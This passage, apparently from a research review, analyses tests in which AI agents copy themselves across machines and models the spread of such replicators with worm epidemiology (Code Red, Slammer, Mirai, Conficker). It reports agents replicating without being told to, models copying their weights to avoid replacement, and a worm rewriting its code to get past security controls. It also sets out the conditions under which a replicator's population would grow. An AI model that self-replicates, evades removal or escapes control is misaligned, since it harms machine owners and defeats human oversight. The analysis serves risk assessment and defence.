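| Runs in which the new copy answered | 9 (19%) | 10 (9%) | 6 (6%) |
| Working copies per machine controlled | 30% | 9% | 7% |

The copies broke in more often than the original did, probably because their targets were easier for the model. But after the break-in, they succeeded less often. The share of controlled machines that ended up with a working copy fell from 30% in the first hop to 9% in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Later agents found the model's files about as often as before. But once the weights had arrived, all nine copies answered in the first hop, compared with 10 of 22 in the second and 6 of 16 in the third.

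One plausible cause of the decline is that agents inherited earlier agents' mistakes. The first agent worked on a machine that the researchers had prepared, while each later agent worked on one that another agent had set up in its own way. Over many generations, these mistakes could accumulate until a line of copies died out, even if nobody tried to stop it. Three hops are too few to show whether this would happen, and the rates for the second and third hops are so close that the decline may already have stopped.

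Saving the successful machines also hides how rarely a full chain would succeed. With a single attempt at each hop, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. A real replicator could try again after a failure, so this figure is not a limit on how far it could spread. In another version of the test, the agent that installed the copy also had to start the next attack from that copy, which is closer to what a replicator must do. The two Qwen models that tried this succeeded in 3 of 48 runs.

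The chain across three continents ran without these interruptions and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave only one instruction, to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. Each agent then copied the weights, the harness and the original instruction to the next machine and started a new agent there. Everything the next generation needed had to be copied with it, whereas the Fudan test never required the login to reach the copy. The chain is a demonstration and does not provide a success rate. If each hop succeeded 33% of the time, as in the model's first-hop runs, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

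Guan's worm produced longer chains, with runs reaching 5.1 generations on average and two of the fifteen reaching a seventh. This is good evidence that the harness survives repeated copying, including onto machines with different operating systems. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the shared pool gave every generation the same properly installed one. Installation faults therefore could not accumulate as they seem to have done in Palisade's test.

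Later generations can also do better than earlier ones. According to Nolan, Anthropic's researchers let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies can evidently pass on solutions as well as faults, so a success rate measured on the first generation, as most published rates are, could be too high or too low for the tenth.

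### How far the harness moves a score

The notes also give the clearest measurement of what a harness can add, since the rate nearly doubled without any retraining. The 84% is the best result among the later generations, so the typical gain was probably smaller. In Palisade's data, fixing the handover alone would in theory also have doubled the rate. Either change can move a score as much as a new generation of models might, without altering the weights.

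Guan and colleagues suspected that small models had done badly in earlier tests more because they lacked technical facts than because they reasoned poorly. They therefore built a harness that divides the attack into phases, gives the model only the information each phase requires, records what has failed, and makes the agent drop an approach that isn't working. They say this compensates for a small model's weaknesses "to a surprising degree". The results are consistent with that, but the targets differed from those in earlier tests, so it is impossible to say how many points the harness contributed.

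Comparisons between models have the same problem. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. Both figures come from fewer than 50 runs, and the two models did different tasks. Qwen used an existing coding harness with two agents and copied its own fairly small weights, while GPT-5.4 used a custom harness with one agent and had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each difference could have favoured either model. The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that matters for a red line, which is that by spring 2026 a model anyone could download and run on one processor was able to complete the sequence in a substantial share of runs.

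Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task, so its success rates are closer to a lower bound on what the models can do than to an upper bound. Regulators who set a threshold at 50% would have to decide whether a model that succeeds 30% of the time with an ordinary harness would already exceed the threshold with a good one.

### Obstacles the tests removed

The tests were also easier than real attacks. Real company networks have firewalls, limits on repeated requests, and software that looks for intruders. Palisade's targets had none of these, and each had a single, simple weakness. Breaking into the web application also revealed a login for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely do. Guan's network had no antivirus or active defence, but the researchers also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm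 hide.

Anthropic went further and removed logins, so its agents never had to break in. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in every trial but one, in which it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman call these results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". That seems right, and it makes the criticism that they rigged the test somewhat unfair, since they were asking whether an agent could do the rest of the job if it didn't have to break in.

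Of all the obstacles, the tests provide the least evidence about finding targets. Palisade told its agents which machine to attack. Guan's worm had to scan the network, but every machine it found had at least one weakness it could exploit. If only one machine in a hundred had such a weakness and the agent could not tell which, it would need about 230 attempts per takeover at the measured success rate of 44%, compared with two or three in the experiment. Faster screening would reduce that number, but none of the three tests measured how well an agent can screen.

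The supply of suitable hardware is easier to study. Palisade put graphics processors in every target, and Guan put them in 5 of 33 machines. Both shares are probably higher than in most offices. Anthropic's researchers tested whether a replicator could do without graphics processors. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, across them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The researchers did this part themselves. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

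At that speed the model writes roughly one word every three seconds. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that setting up a model on one new device would take 71 to 150 hours, or three to six days, whereas Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for a whole replication. Even a very large population would not have much computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, which controlled about two million devices of this kind, could hold some 133,000 such groups of 15, according to 华尔街见闻, but together they would match only about 40 H100s. Such a population would be of little use for running a powerful AI system, but the worry is that it could last, because its hosts are scattered through people's living rooms and nobody maintains them.

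### The forecast for small models

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified chain, though stronger closed models also completed it. It is too large for the devices in question, so Zhou and Freeman estimated when a model small enough to spread this way would be as capable. They concluded that this would happen by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. According to 虎嗅网, they used an index that combines a model's results on many tests. Open models with fewer than 30 billion weights had been gaining about 13.7 points a year on that index, and the researchers calculated when the trend would reach GLM-5.2's score.

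The method assumes that two models with the same general score are about equally good at replication. The Fudan data give this some support. General ability correlated strongly with success at replication (0.69), though this leaves about half of the variation unexplained. A small model may also be unable to keep a long sequence of steps in order, which matters for replication. On the other hand, the forecast leaves out any improvement in harnesses, and the gain from notes suggests that this could be large. The date is a reasonable rough guess, but it could be off by many months.

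By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a test in which a small model completed the chain. Meeting the forecast would mean only that such a model could spread among devices that don't ask for a login. The smallest models are much further behind. Saxton put one with a billion weights on the computer that controls the lights in his house, a device with 4 gigabytes of memory, and gave it a list of three things it could switch on. It tried to switch on a garage light, which was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's experiment proves little, but a single device of this kind cannot hold a model close to the size of those in Anthropic's forecast, so the researchers had to join 15 of them together.

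### Whether systems try

In all of these tests, the agent was told to spread. Their closest measure of propensity is how often the models refused, which varied widely. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of Palisade's runs at the first hop, in none of 114 at the second and in 78% of 421 at the third. The researchers attributed the third figure to the target's name, which appeared in the prompt, and introduced a different target. If a name can have that much effect, a refusal rate depends at least as much on the wording of the request as on the model.

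Studies seem to contradict one another on whether models replicate without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, published in September 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave agents access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together by software called Kubernetes. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

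The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Kubernetes is widely used for automatic scaling, so an agent that controls a cluster and is struggling with its task has an obvious reason to start more copies, and an engineer in its place might do the same. Starting those copies without approval still violates several of the red lines, but they run on hardware that the machines' owner controls, and they do not imply that the agent wanted to survive or escape. AISI was looking for a much narrower category, attempts that nothing in the task had prompted.

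The strength of a zero result also depends on how many runs the testers watched. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without an attempt would leave room for a rate of 0.3%. Even a rate that low would mean 3,000 attempts per million runs, and a company might run an agent millions of times a week.

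Air and colleagues cite 2024 work by Meinke and others in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they were about to be replaced. As in the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, the researchers had designed a situation in which copying served a goal the model already had. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often models would attempt this in ordinary use, but they do provide good evidence that a low rate in one setting does not carry over to another.

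Guan's worm falls between these extremes. It had instructions to spread, but none to alter itself. Yet it rewrote its own code several times after an attempt had failed, and some of these rewrites got it past security controls on the machine. A test that recorded only whether the agent followed its instructions would have missed this, because the agent was following them by a method nobody had suggested. Testers could look for the same thing in ordinary work by giving an agent an overloaded service and a fixed limit on the number of copies, and recording how often it exceeds the limit.

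## How computer worms spread and how their spread is modelled

An AI system that copies itself reliably in a test may never produce a growing population. Whether the population grows depends on how many copies each copy makes before somebody removes it, and nobody has measured this for AI systems outside a laboratory. The closest evidence comes from computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. Researchers have tracked several large outbreaks as they happened and modelled them with the mathematics of infectious disease.

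### Chains of copies

The simplest model, called a branching process, ignores both time and the supply of machines. Each copy independently makes a random number of further copies, whose average is the reproduction number, R. If R is 0.9, one starting copy leads to an average of 0.9 copies in the first generation, 0.81 in the second, and 0.9ⁿ in generation *n*. By the fiftieth generation the average is about 0.005. A generation can't contain part of a copy, so the chance that the fiftieth contains any copies is at most about 0.5%. The chain eventually dies out, and its average total size, counting the first copy, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − R), or ten copies.

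When R is above 1, the average number of copies grows without limit, but a chain can still die out because its first few copies fail. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of making two copies and a 40% chance of making none, so that R is 1.2. Let *q* be the chance that the chain dies out. Either the first copy makes nothing, or it makes two copies and both of their chains die out, so *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*². The solutions are 1 and two-thirds, and the smaller one is correct, so two-thirds of such chains die out. With ten separate starting copies, all ten chains would die out only about 2% of the time.

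The chance of dying out also depends on how unevenly the copies reproduce. If one copy in a hundred makes 120 copies and the rest make none, R is again 1.2, but a chain from a single copy dies out more than 99% of the time. Seeing a few chains die out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, applied the branching process to worms that try internet addresses at random. For such a worm, R is the number of addresses that an infected machine tries, multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. For Code Red, which spread among web servers in July 2001, they assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, or one in 11,930, so an infected machine had to try more than 11,930 addresses for R to exceed 1. If every machine had stopped after 10,000, R would have been 0.84,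 and they calculated a 99% chance that the worm would have infected fewer than 360 machines in total. R depends on the total number of addresses each machine tries, however quickly or slowly it tries them, so a worm's speed alone does not determine whether it dies out.

### A limited supply of machines

A branching process can grow for ever, but a real worm runs out of targets. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *I* the number that have the worm. At the start, each infected machine finds β victims per hour. Later, some of the machines it finds already have the worm, and only a share 1 − *I*/*N* of its finds are new. The number of infected machines therefore rises at the rate

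d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*).

This is the logistic equation. While *I* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(β*t*). As *I* approaches *N*, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used this equation to describe Code Red. They assumed that the worm chose its targets completely at random, that every infected machine was equally effective, and that nobody patched, cleaned or switched off a machine during the outbreak. They estimated β at about 1.8 per hour. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and one starting copy, the worm would take 7.1 hours to infect half of them and another 2.6 hours to reach 99%. Such an outbreak looks minor for most of the time in which defenders could still prevent it, with only about 540 machines infected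 after three and a half hours.

### Removal, R and speed

Removal gives the worm a second way to stop. Let γ be the removal rate, written μ in the earlier discussion of survival times, and let *S* be the number of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. Then

d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(*S*/*N*) − γ*I*.

At the start, nearly every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so *S*/*N* is close to 1. An infected machine makes β copies per hour and stays infected for 1/γ hours on average, so R = β/γ. This version of the model, in which removed machines become immune, comes from the epidemiologists Kermack and McKendrick. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) explains that the number of infected machines rises only while *S* exceeds a critical value, which in the notation used here means that *S*/*N* must be above 1/R. If R is 4, defenders can prevent an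 outbreak by patching just over three-quarters of the vulnerable machines beforehand, without removing infections any faster.

The worm doesn't infect every vulnerable machine, even when R is well above 1. Suppose it eventually infects a share *z* of them. Each infected machine makes R successful attempts on average, spread over all the vulnerable machines, so each one receives R*z* on average. If the attempts land at random, the share of machines that receive none and escape infection is e^(−R*z*), so *z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*). The worm infects about 18% of the machines if R is 1.1, 58% if R is 1.5, 80% if R is 2 and 94% if R is 3. When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the predicted size of the outbreak.

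*Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, proves that the same equation also gives the chance that a single starting copy sets off a large outbreak. The proof is for a model in which every infected machine stays active for the same length of time and can reach every other machine. When R is 1.5, the worm has a 42% chance of dying out early and a 58% chance of causing a large outbreak, which would infect 58% of the machines.

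Populations with the same R can grow at different speeds. Early on, the growth rate is β − γ and the doubling time is 0.693/(β − γ), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If each copy makes 0.3 copies a day (β) and has a removal rate of 0.1 a day (γ), R is 3 and the population doubles about every three and a half days. If both rates are per hour instead, R is still 3 but the population doubles about every three and a half hours.

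Calculating R from a doubling time requires the generation time, the average time between a copy's start and the start of its own copies. Suppose a population doubles every day and the generation time is two days. If every copy reproduces exactly two days after it starts, each generation must be four times the size of the one before, so R is 4. If copies reproduce at a constant rate until a constant removal rate ends them, as in the equation above, R is 1 plus the growth rate times the generation time, or 1 + 0.693 × 2 ≈ 2.4. R is lower in this case because copies made early can start reproducing sooner and so contribute more to growth. Since populations with the same doubling time and average generation time can have quite different values of R, an investigator also needs to know how the copying times vary to estimate R well.

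### The shape of the network

The models described so far assume that any infected machine can reach any other. That assumption suits Code Red, but many viruses spread only along particular connections. Melissa and Love Bug, two email viruses that Zou and colleagues mention, could reach only people in a victim's address book. An AI agent that relied on logins it found on each machine would be similarly limited.

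According to *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks* (Xu, Lu and Xu, 2012), Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM began the mathematical study of computer viruses in 1991 by adapting models of biological epidemics. At the time, people spread viruses mainly by sharing disks. As Zou and colleagues describe, the IBM group's studies from 1991 to 1993 covered random networks, tree-like hierarchies and grids in which each machine was in contact only with its neighbours. The network's shape affects how fast a virus spreads. On a grid, infected machines form a patch that grows only at its edge, so their number rises roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially.

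Kephart and White also assumed that a cleaned machine could catch the virus again at once. In the fully mixed version of their model, a virus with R above 1 settles at a steady level where a fraction 1 − 1/R of machines is infected. If R is 1.25, one machine in five is infected at any time. Zou and colleagues object that this doesn't suit a single worm, because people who clean a machine usually patch it too. They are right about patching, but rebooting a machine also removed Code Red and left it open to reinfection, so a realistic model would need to include both removal that prevents reinfection and removal that doesn't.

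Real networks are often very uneven, with a few machines that have far more connections than the rest. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that this can make the threshold almost disappear. A well-connected machine is both more likely to catch a virus and able to pass it to more machines. For a network with no other pattern in its connections, their threshold is

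infection rate per connection / removal rate = ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩,

where *k* is a machine's number of connections and the brackets mean an average over all machines. In a network of 1,000 machines with four connections each, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. Now give 990 machines two connections each and the other ten 200 each. The average is still about four, but half of all connections lead to one of the ten hubs, and the threshold falls to about 0.01. A virus 25 times less infectious could persist. In an infinitely large network of the kind they studied, the average of *k*² is infinite and the threshold is zero. Finite networks always have one, though it can be very low, and a virus just above it may infect only a small share of machines.

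Later researchers found a threshold that doesn't require a special kind of network. Draief and colleagues consider the routes an infection could take through a network, which they represent as a table with a 1 for each pair of connected machines and a 0 for every other pair. In a large network, the number of routes grows with each extra step by a factor that approaches the table's largest eigenvalue, λ₁. If an infected machine has a chance *p* of infecting each neighbour before its removal, the expected number of infections along these routes changes by a factor of about *p*λ₁ per step. When *p*λ₁ is below 1, the total stays small. Draief and colleagues proved that if the infection starts from one machine in a network of *n*, the expected total is at most √*n*/(1 − *p*λ₁). If every machine has *d* neighbours, λ₁ equals *d*, and the threshold becomes the familiar condition that *pd*, or roughly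 R, is below 1.

The starting point can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a star-shaped network has a hub connected to 10,000 machines with no other connections, and *p* is 0.5%. Then λ₁ is 100 and *p*λ₁ is 0.5, well below the threshold. An infection that starts at the hub reaches 51 machines on average, including the hub, while one that starts anywhere else reaches about 1.25. A test that releases a worm on an ordinary workstation could therefore miss the danger of one starting on a central server.

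Exceeding Draief's threshold doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, because λ₁ also counts routes that lead straight back to machines already infected. On a ring, each machine has two neighbours and λ₁ is 2. If *p* is 0.9, *p*λ₁ is 1.8, but the infection can only move outwards in two directions, and it stops in each direction at the first failed transmission. On average it reaches 19 machines, no matter how large the ring is.

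In 2012, Xu and colleagues extended the eigenvalue approach to networks whose machines can also be infected from outside, for instance by a malicious website. In their model, the infection never dies out completely. Suppose R is 0.9 and an outsider starts one new chain a day. Each chain eventually contains ten copies on average, so once the numbers settle, about ten new copies appear every day. An observer who saw this steady stream of infections might wrongly conclude that R was at least 1. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics in Networks* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to infection and removal rates that change over time. On a fixed network where all machines have the same removal rate, the infection dies out if the long-run average removal rate, divided by the average infection rate, exceeds λ₁. Short lapses in defence don't prevent that, but they can make the outbreak much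 larger before it ends.

### Four measured outbreaks

The table compares four large outbreaks. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) counts the machines that Code Red infected, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) does the same for Slammer. The Mirai figures come from *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* (Bursztein). The Conficker peak is a rough estimate, worked back from the final count and the median weekly decline that Asghari and colleagues measured.

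| Worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time | How researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (July 2001) | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 23 to 37 minutes, depending on the estimate | Probes sent to unused addresses |
| Slammer (January 2003) | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Probes sent to monitored and unused networks |
| Conficker (from November 2008) | Roughly 6 million at its peak | No comparable figure | Infected machines contacting sinkholes |
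| Mirai (from August 2016) | More than 600,000 at its peak | 76 minutes | Probes sent to decoy machines |

None of these methods gives a complete count. The main instrument for Code Red was a network that covered one address in 256 and had almost no real users, so nearly all the traffic it received was suspicious. Moore and colleagues counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two probes to addresses with no machine behind them. At the observed rate of 11 probes a second, a newly infected machine would hit their network within 23 seconds on average. On a network covering one address in 65,536, the first probe would take about 100 minutes to arrive. Counts of distinct machines on small networks therefore lag behind the outbreak, and Staniford and colleagues fitted their model to the number of probes instead.

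Counting addresses over longer periods causes the opposite error, an overcount, because home connections often change address. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

### Code Red

The first version of Code Red hardly spread. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every infected machine tried the same addresses in the same order. New copies repeated the work of earlier ones, and the number of infected machines grew linearly. The version released on 19 July fixed this, changed little else, and spread exponentially. A count of attempts is therefore a poor measure of β unless the copies search independently.

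Staniford and colleagues obtained their contact rate of 1.8 per hour from hourly counts of probes at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines was proportional to e^(1.8*t*), with *t* in hours, so it doubled every (ln 2)/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes.

The Slammer study gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, and a set of slides on Slammer, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, gives about 40, but 26 minutes fits the data better. Moore, Shannon and claffy compared their own counts with a logistic curve that had a contact rate of 1.6 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 26 minutes. That curve rises from about 120 machines at 11:00 to 180,000 at 16:00. With a doubling time of 37 minutes, it would have reached only about 33,000. The 37-minute figure may be an hour divided by 1.6, which is the average time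 an infected machine took to find one victim. The infected population doubles sooner because new victims start searching immediately.

Calculating β from its parts gives a much wider range. The slides give Code Red's speed as about six probes a second. With one address in 11,930 vulnerable, that means 1.8 victims an hour, which is consistent with the fitted value. But the 11 probes a second that Moore and colleagues report would mean 3.3 victims an hour and a doubling time of less than 13 minutes. The observed growth was too slow for that, so either the typical machine probed more slowly or many of its probes never arrived.

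The logistic model fits the worm's early spread well but not its later spread. It predicts that probes level off once the worm has infected nearly every vulnerable machine, but they fell during the last several hours of 19 July, before the worm stopped spreading at midnight as programmed. Zou and colleagues attribute the fall to two things the model leaves out. People were patching, cleaning and disconnecting machines, and more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped sending probes before midnight. The worm's traffic had also overloaded some routers, which slowed its search for new machines.

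With both effects included, Zou and colleagues matched the later data well. In their best fit, β starts at 16 times γ, so R was about 16. But they chose several parameters to fit one outbreak, so a good match was to be expected. The more useful result is that, more than a year after the outbreak, they still disagreed with Staniford and colleagues about whether the worm had run out of targets. Staniford and colleagues thought it had found the bulk of vulnerable servers by about 19:00, whereas Zou and colleagues put the share at roughly 60%. Both groups inferred the share from the shape of the curve, and neither had a count of vulnerable servers.

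A single removal rate also hides large differences between countries. When Moore and colleagues checked infected machines in mid-August, owners had patched about 66% of those in the United Kingdom, 60% in the United States, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Many infected machines appeared to be office computers that people switched off in the evening, so β varied with the time of day.

A worm can also favour nearby addresses. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared that August, sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and the rest to addresses similar to its own. This let it spread quickly within an organisation once it had passed the firewall. Staniford and colleagues say such a worm is much harder to model, because its spread depends on how the vulnerable machines are clustered.

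### Slammer

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, provides the cleanest test of the basic equation. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Early on, an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine would find a victim about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. This is close to the measured figure, and a somewhat larger number of vulnerable machines would remove the difference.

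According to the slides, the model fit Slammer's spread for about 40 seconds. Slammer sent packets as fast as each machine's connection allowed, and infected machines were soon competing for the same links. After about three minutes the worm reached its full rate of 55 million probes a second. If it had infected most of the 75,000 machines by then, each was sending about 730 probes a second, less than a fifth of the earlier average. The worm's growth therefore reduced β, which the model treats as constant.

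Removal hardly affected Slammer's spread. Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within the first ten minutes. The filters reduced congestion but did not limit the number of infections.

The count of 75,000 is a minimum. Slammer's author made mistakes in the random number generator, so each copy could reach only some of the internet's addresses, and some copies never probed the monitored networks. Two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, the most accurate monitor also stopped recording for a while.

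### Mirai and Conficker

Mirai infected home routers, cameras and similar devices, at first by trying a fixed list of 64 factory-set logins. It relied partly on central servers to replicate. An infected device searched for other vulnerable devices and reported them to the servers, which arranged for installing the worm on them, so shutting down the servers could interrupt its growth.

Bursztein writes that the Mirai botnet started from a single address on 1 August 2016 and doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. At that pace, one infected device would have become about 500,000 within a day. Mirai reached 65,000 in that time, so its growth had already slowed. It took until November to make about three more doublings and reach its peak of more than 600,000. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed the botnet for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

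The later growth came after Mirai's author released its source code at the end of September and other criminals built competing versions, so it was not really a continuation of the first outbreak. One version added a new way to attack routers and knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's offline while trying to infect them. The number of vulnerable devices, which the logistic model treats as fixed, therefore changed whenever somebody modified the worm.

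Conficker is the hardest of the four to fit. It spread through shared folders and USB drives as well as by attacking Windows machines over the network, so no single contact rate describes it. The sinkhole records began in early 2009, weeks after it started spreading, so they missed its early growth. A worm that doubled every week could go from one machine to six million in less than six months, but Conficker took about two years to reach its peak in most countries. Either it grew more slowly than that on average, or it infected the easy targets early and then depended on small numbers of newly exposed machines. The logistic model doesn't account for newly exposed machines, or for a decline in infections after the peak.

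### Estimating an outbreak while it is happening

The growth rate is the easiest quantity to estimate early. An observer can plot the logarithm of the number of infected machines against time and measure the slope. A monitor that detects only 1% of infections gives the same slope as one that detects them all, as long as that share stays constant. On the morning of 1 August 2001, when Code Red returned, Staniford (2001) estimated a rate of 0.75 victims per hour in a message to a security mailing list. By the evening, *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001) had revised the estimate only slightly, to about 0.7.

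The slope alone doesn't determine R, because R also depends on how long machines stay infected. Early in an outbreak, few infections have ended, and those that have are mostly short, so averaging only completed infections would underestimate how long infections last and therefore R. Counting removals per infected machine-hour avoids this error but requires tracking individual machines.

The worm's final size is even harder to estimate. While it has infected only a small share of vulnerable machines, the curve looks the same whether there are 100,000 of those machines or ten million. Under the logistic model, the growth rate falls by a tenth only once the worm has infected a tenth of all vulnerable machines. At Code Red's contact rate, it would then reach half of them within about 75 minutes, which leaves little time to use an estimate of the final size.

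Even a visible bend in the growth curve may be a measurement error. On the morning of 1 August, claffy (2001) reported in *Code Red growth stats* that the count had grown exponentially until about an hour earlier. Her group could not tell whether it had levelled off because the worm had peaked or because the worm's traffic had overloaded their monitor.

Staniford tried to estimate the number of vulnerable machines from the worm's growth rate. A randomly searching worm finds victims in proportion to how common they are, so if its code is unchanged, slower growth means fewer targets. He calculated that about 45% as many machines were vulnerable on 1 August as on 19 July, and he and his colleagues later put the figure at just under 40%. Other measurements suggest it was higher. Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the machines infected in July and found that owners had patched only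 32% of them before the worm returned, which leaves 68% vulnerable. They also saw about 275,000 addresses spreading the worm on 1 August, or 77% of July's total. Filters could explain part of the gap, because they would slow the worm without fixing the machines behind them. The researchers had agreed on the growth rate within hours, but their estimates of how many machines were still vulnerable differed by nearly a factor of two.

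## Estimating the reproduction number of an AI replicator

For a worm like Code Red, R depends on how many addresses each copy tries and how many of them are vulnerable. An AI replicator often fails even on a suitable machine, which adds a third factor:

R = *n* × *v* × *p*.

Here *n* is the average number of machines a copy tries to spread to before it is removed, *v* is the share of those machines that are both vulnerable and able to run the model, and *p* is the chance that an attempt on such a machine produces a new replicator. Laboratory experiments measure *p*, but *n* and *v* depend on how quickly owners outside the laboratory act and what they have left exposed.

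In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. If those copies could all replicate in turn, and each made one attempt an hour for ten days, *n* would be 240 and R would be 240 × 0.33 × *v*, or about 79*v*. R would then exceed 1 if *v* were above about 1.3%, or one machine in 79. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | *n* | *p* | *v* needed for R = 1 |
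|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 240 | 0.33 | 1.3% |
| Removal after one day | 24 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Removal after 100 days | 2,400 | 0.33 | 0.13% |
| Success rate of Palisade's third hop | 240 | 0.06 | 6.9% |
| Success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 | 240 | 0.81 | 0.5% |
| One attempt every 71 hours | 3.4 | 0.33 | 90% |

The last row uses the shorter of the two set-up times that 虎嗅网 reported for cheap household devices. At that speed, a copy would have to run for nearly two years to make 240 attempts, so slow replicators can spread only where nobody removes them.

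The ten-day figure is the median time to detect an intruder, but the formula requires the mean, which is 14.4 days if the removal rate is constant. Using the mean raises *n* to 346 and lowers the required *v* to 0.9%.

Replicating may also shorten a copy's life. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Suppose each transfer has a chance *d* of raising an alarm that leads the owner to remove both parent and copy. A parent then leaves at most (1 − *d*)/*d* surviving copies on average. This limits R to 1 if *d* is 50% and to 4 if *d* is 20%, however many suitable machines there are.

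Even *p* is uncertain. The worm built by Guan and colleagues had success rates of 44% at taking control and 88% at installation, which multiply to 39% for the whole sequence. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives about 37%. But most of those copies had no model of their own. A separate test that included installing the model had a success rate of 68.8%, and using that in place of 88% lowers *p* to about 30%. This is close to Palisade's 33%, but both figures come from prepared targets.

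### Passing over unsuitable machines

The worked example assumes that a copy spends an hour on every machine, including those that could never run the model. A capable agent would give up on most of them much sooner. Let *T* be a copy's lifetime in hours, *a* the time for a full attempt and *s* the time it takes to rule out an unsuitable machine. Then the average time per machine is *va* + (1 − *v*)*s*, and

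R = *Tvp* / (*va* + (1 − *v*)*s*).

With *T* = 240, *p* = 0.33 and *a* = 1, the required *v* falls from one in 79 to about one in 4,700 if the agent can rule out a machine in one minute, and to one in 280,000 if it can do so in one second. The 1.3% in the first example is therefore not a safety margin, because it depends on how quickly the agent can recognise a hopeless target.

Mistakes in screening limit this gain. If one unsuitable machine in a hundred passes the one-second check and wastes an hour, attempts on unsuitable machines take far more time than the checks, and the required *v* rises to about one in 7,600. Screening also cannot raise R above *Tp*/*a*, which is 79 here, because each full attempt still takes an hour.

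Testers could measure *s* and the screening error rate by putting a few suitable machines among thousands of unsuitable ones and recording how long an agent spends on each kind.

### How many suitable machines there are

Guan and colleagues ran their worm's model on two kinds of Nvidia processor, the A100 and the RTX PRO 6000. They say that processors in these classes have shipped in the millions over the past four years. The hardware is therefore not rare, but many of these processors share a server with others, and many of those servers are unreachable from outside or well defended.

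A small change in the share of machines an agent can break into, which is unknown, can decide whether a replicator spreads. Suppose that a million machines have suitable processors and that an agent could reach and break into 1% of them over the internet. Those 10,000 machines would be about one in 430,000 of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older type that Code Red searched. If the agent could screen each address perfectly in one second, R would be about 0.66, and each line of copies would die out. If the share were 5%, R would be about 3.2, and the replicator could spread.

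The tests don't help estimate this share, because the researchers made every target vulnerable. In Guan's network, *v* was therefore 1 for a copy that carries no model.

Some owners leave inference servers open, so anyone on the internet can send requests to the model. A count of these servers would be closer to the quantity in the formula than sales figures are, because each server can run some model. But a server that accepts requests from strangers does not necessarily let them install software. The count would also miss processors used for other work and machines inside company networks. It could therefore be higher or lower than the number of machines a replicator could use.

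Inside a single network, *v* can be far higher than on the internet, but there are few suitable machines. Five of Guan's 33 machines were meant to have a graphics processor, which makes *v* 15%. With 240 attempts and a *p* of 0.30, the formula gives an R of about 11, although there were only five such machines. R cannot exceed the number of suitable machines a copy can reach, and a worm that has taken over all of them in one network must get into another to keep spreading.

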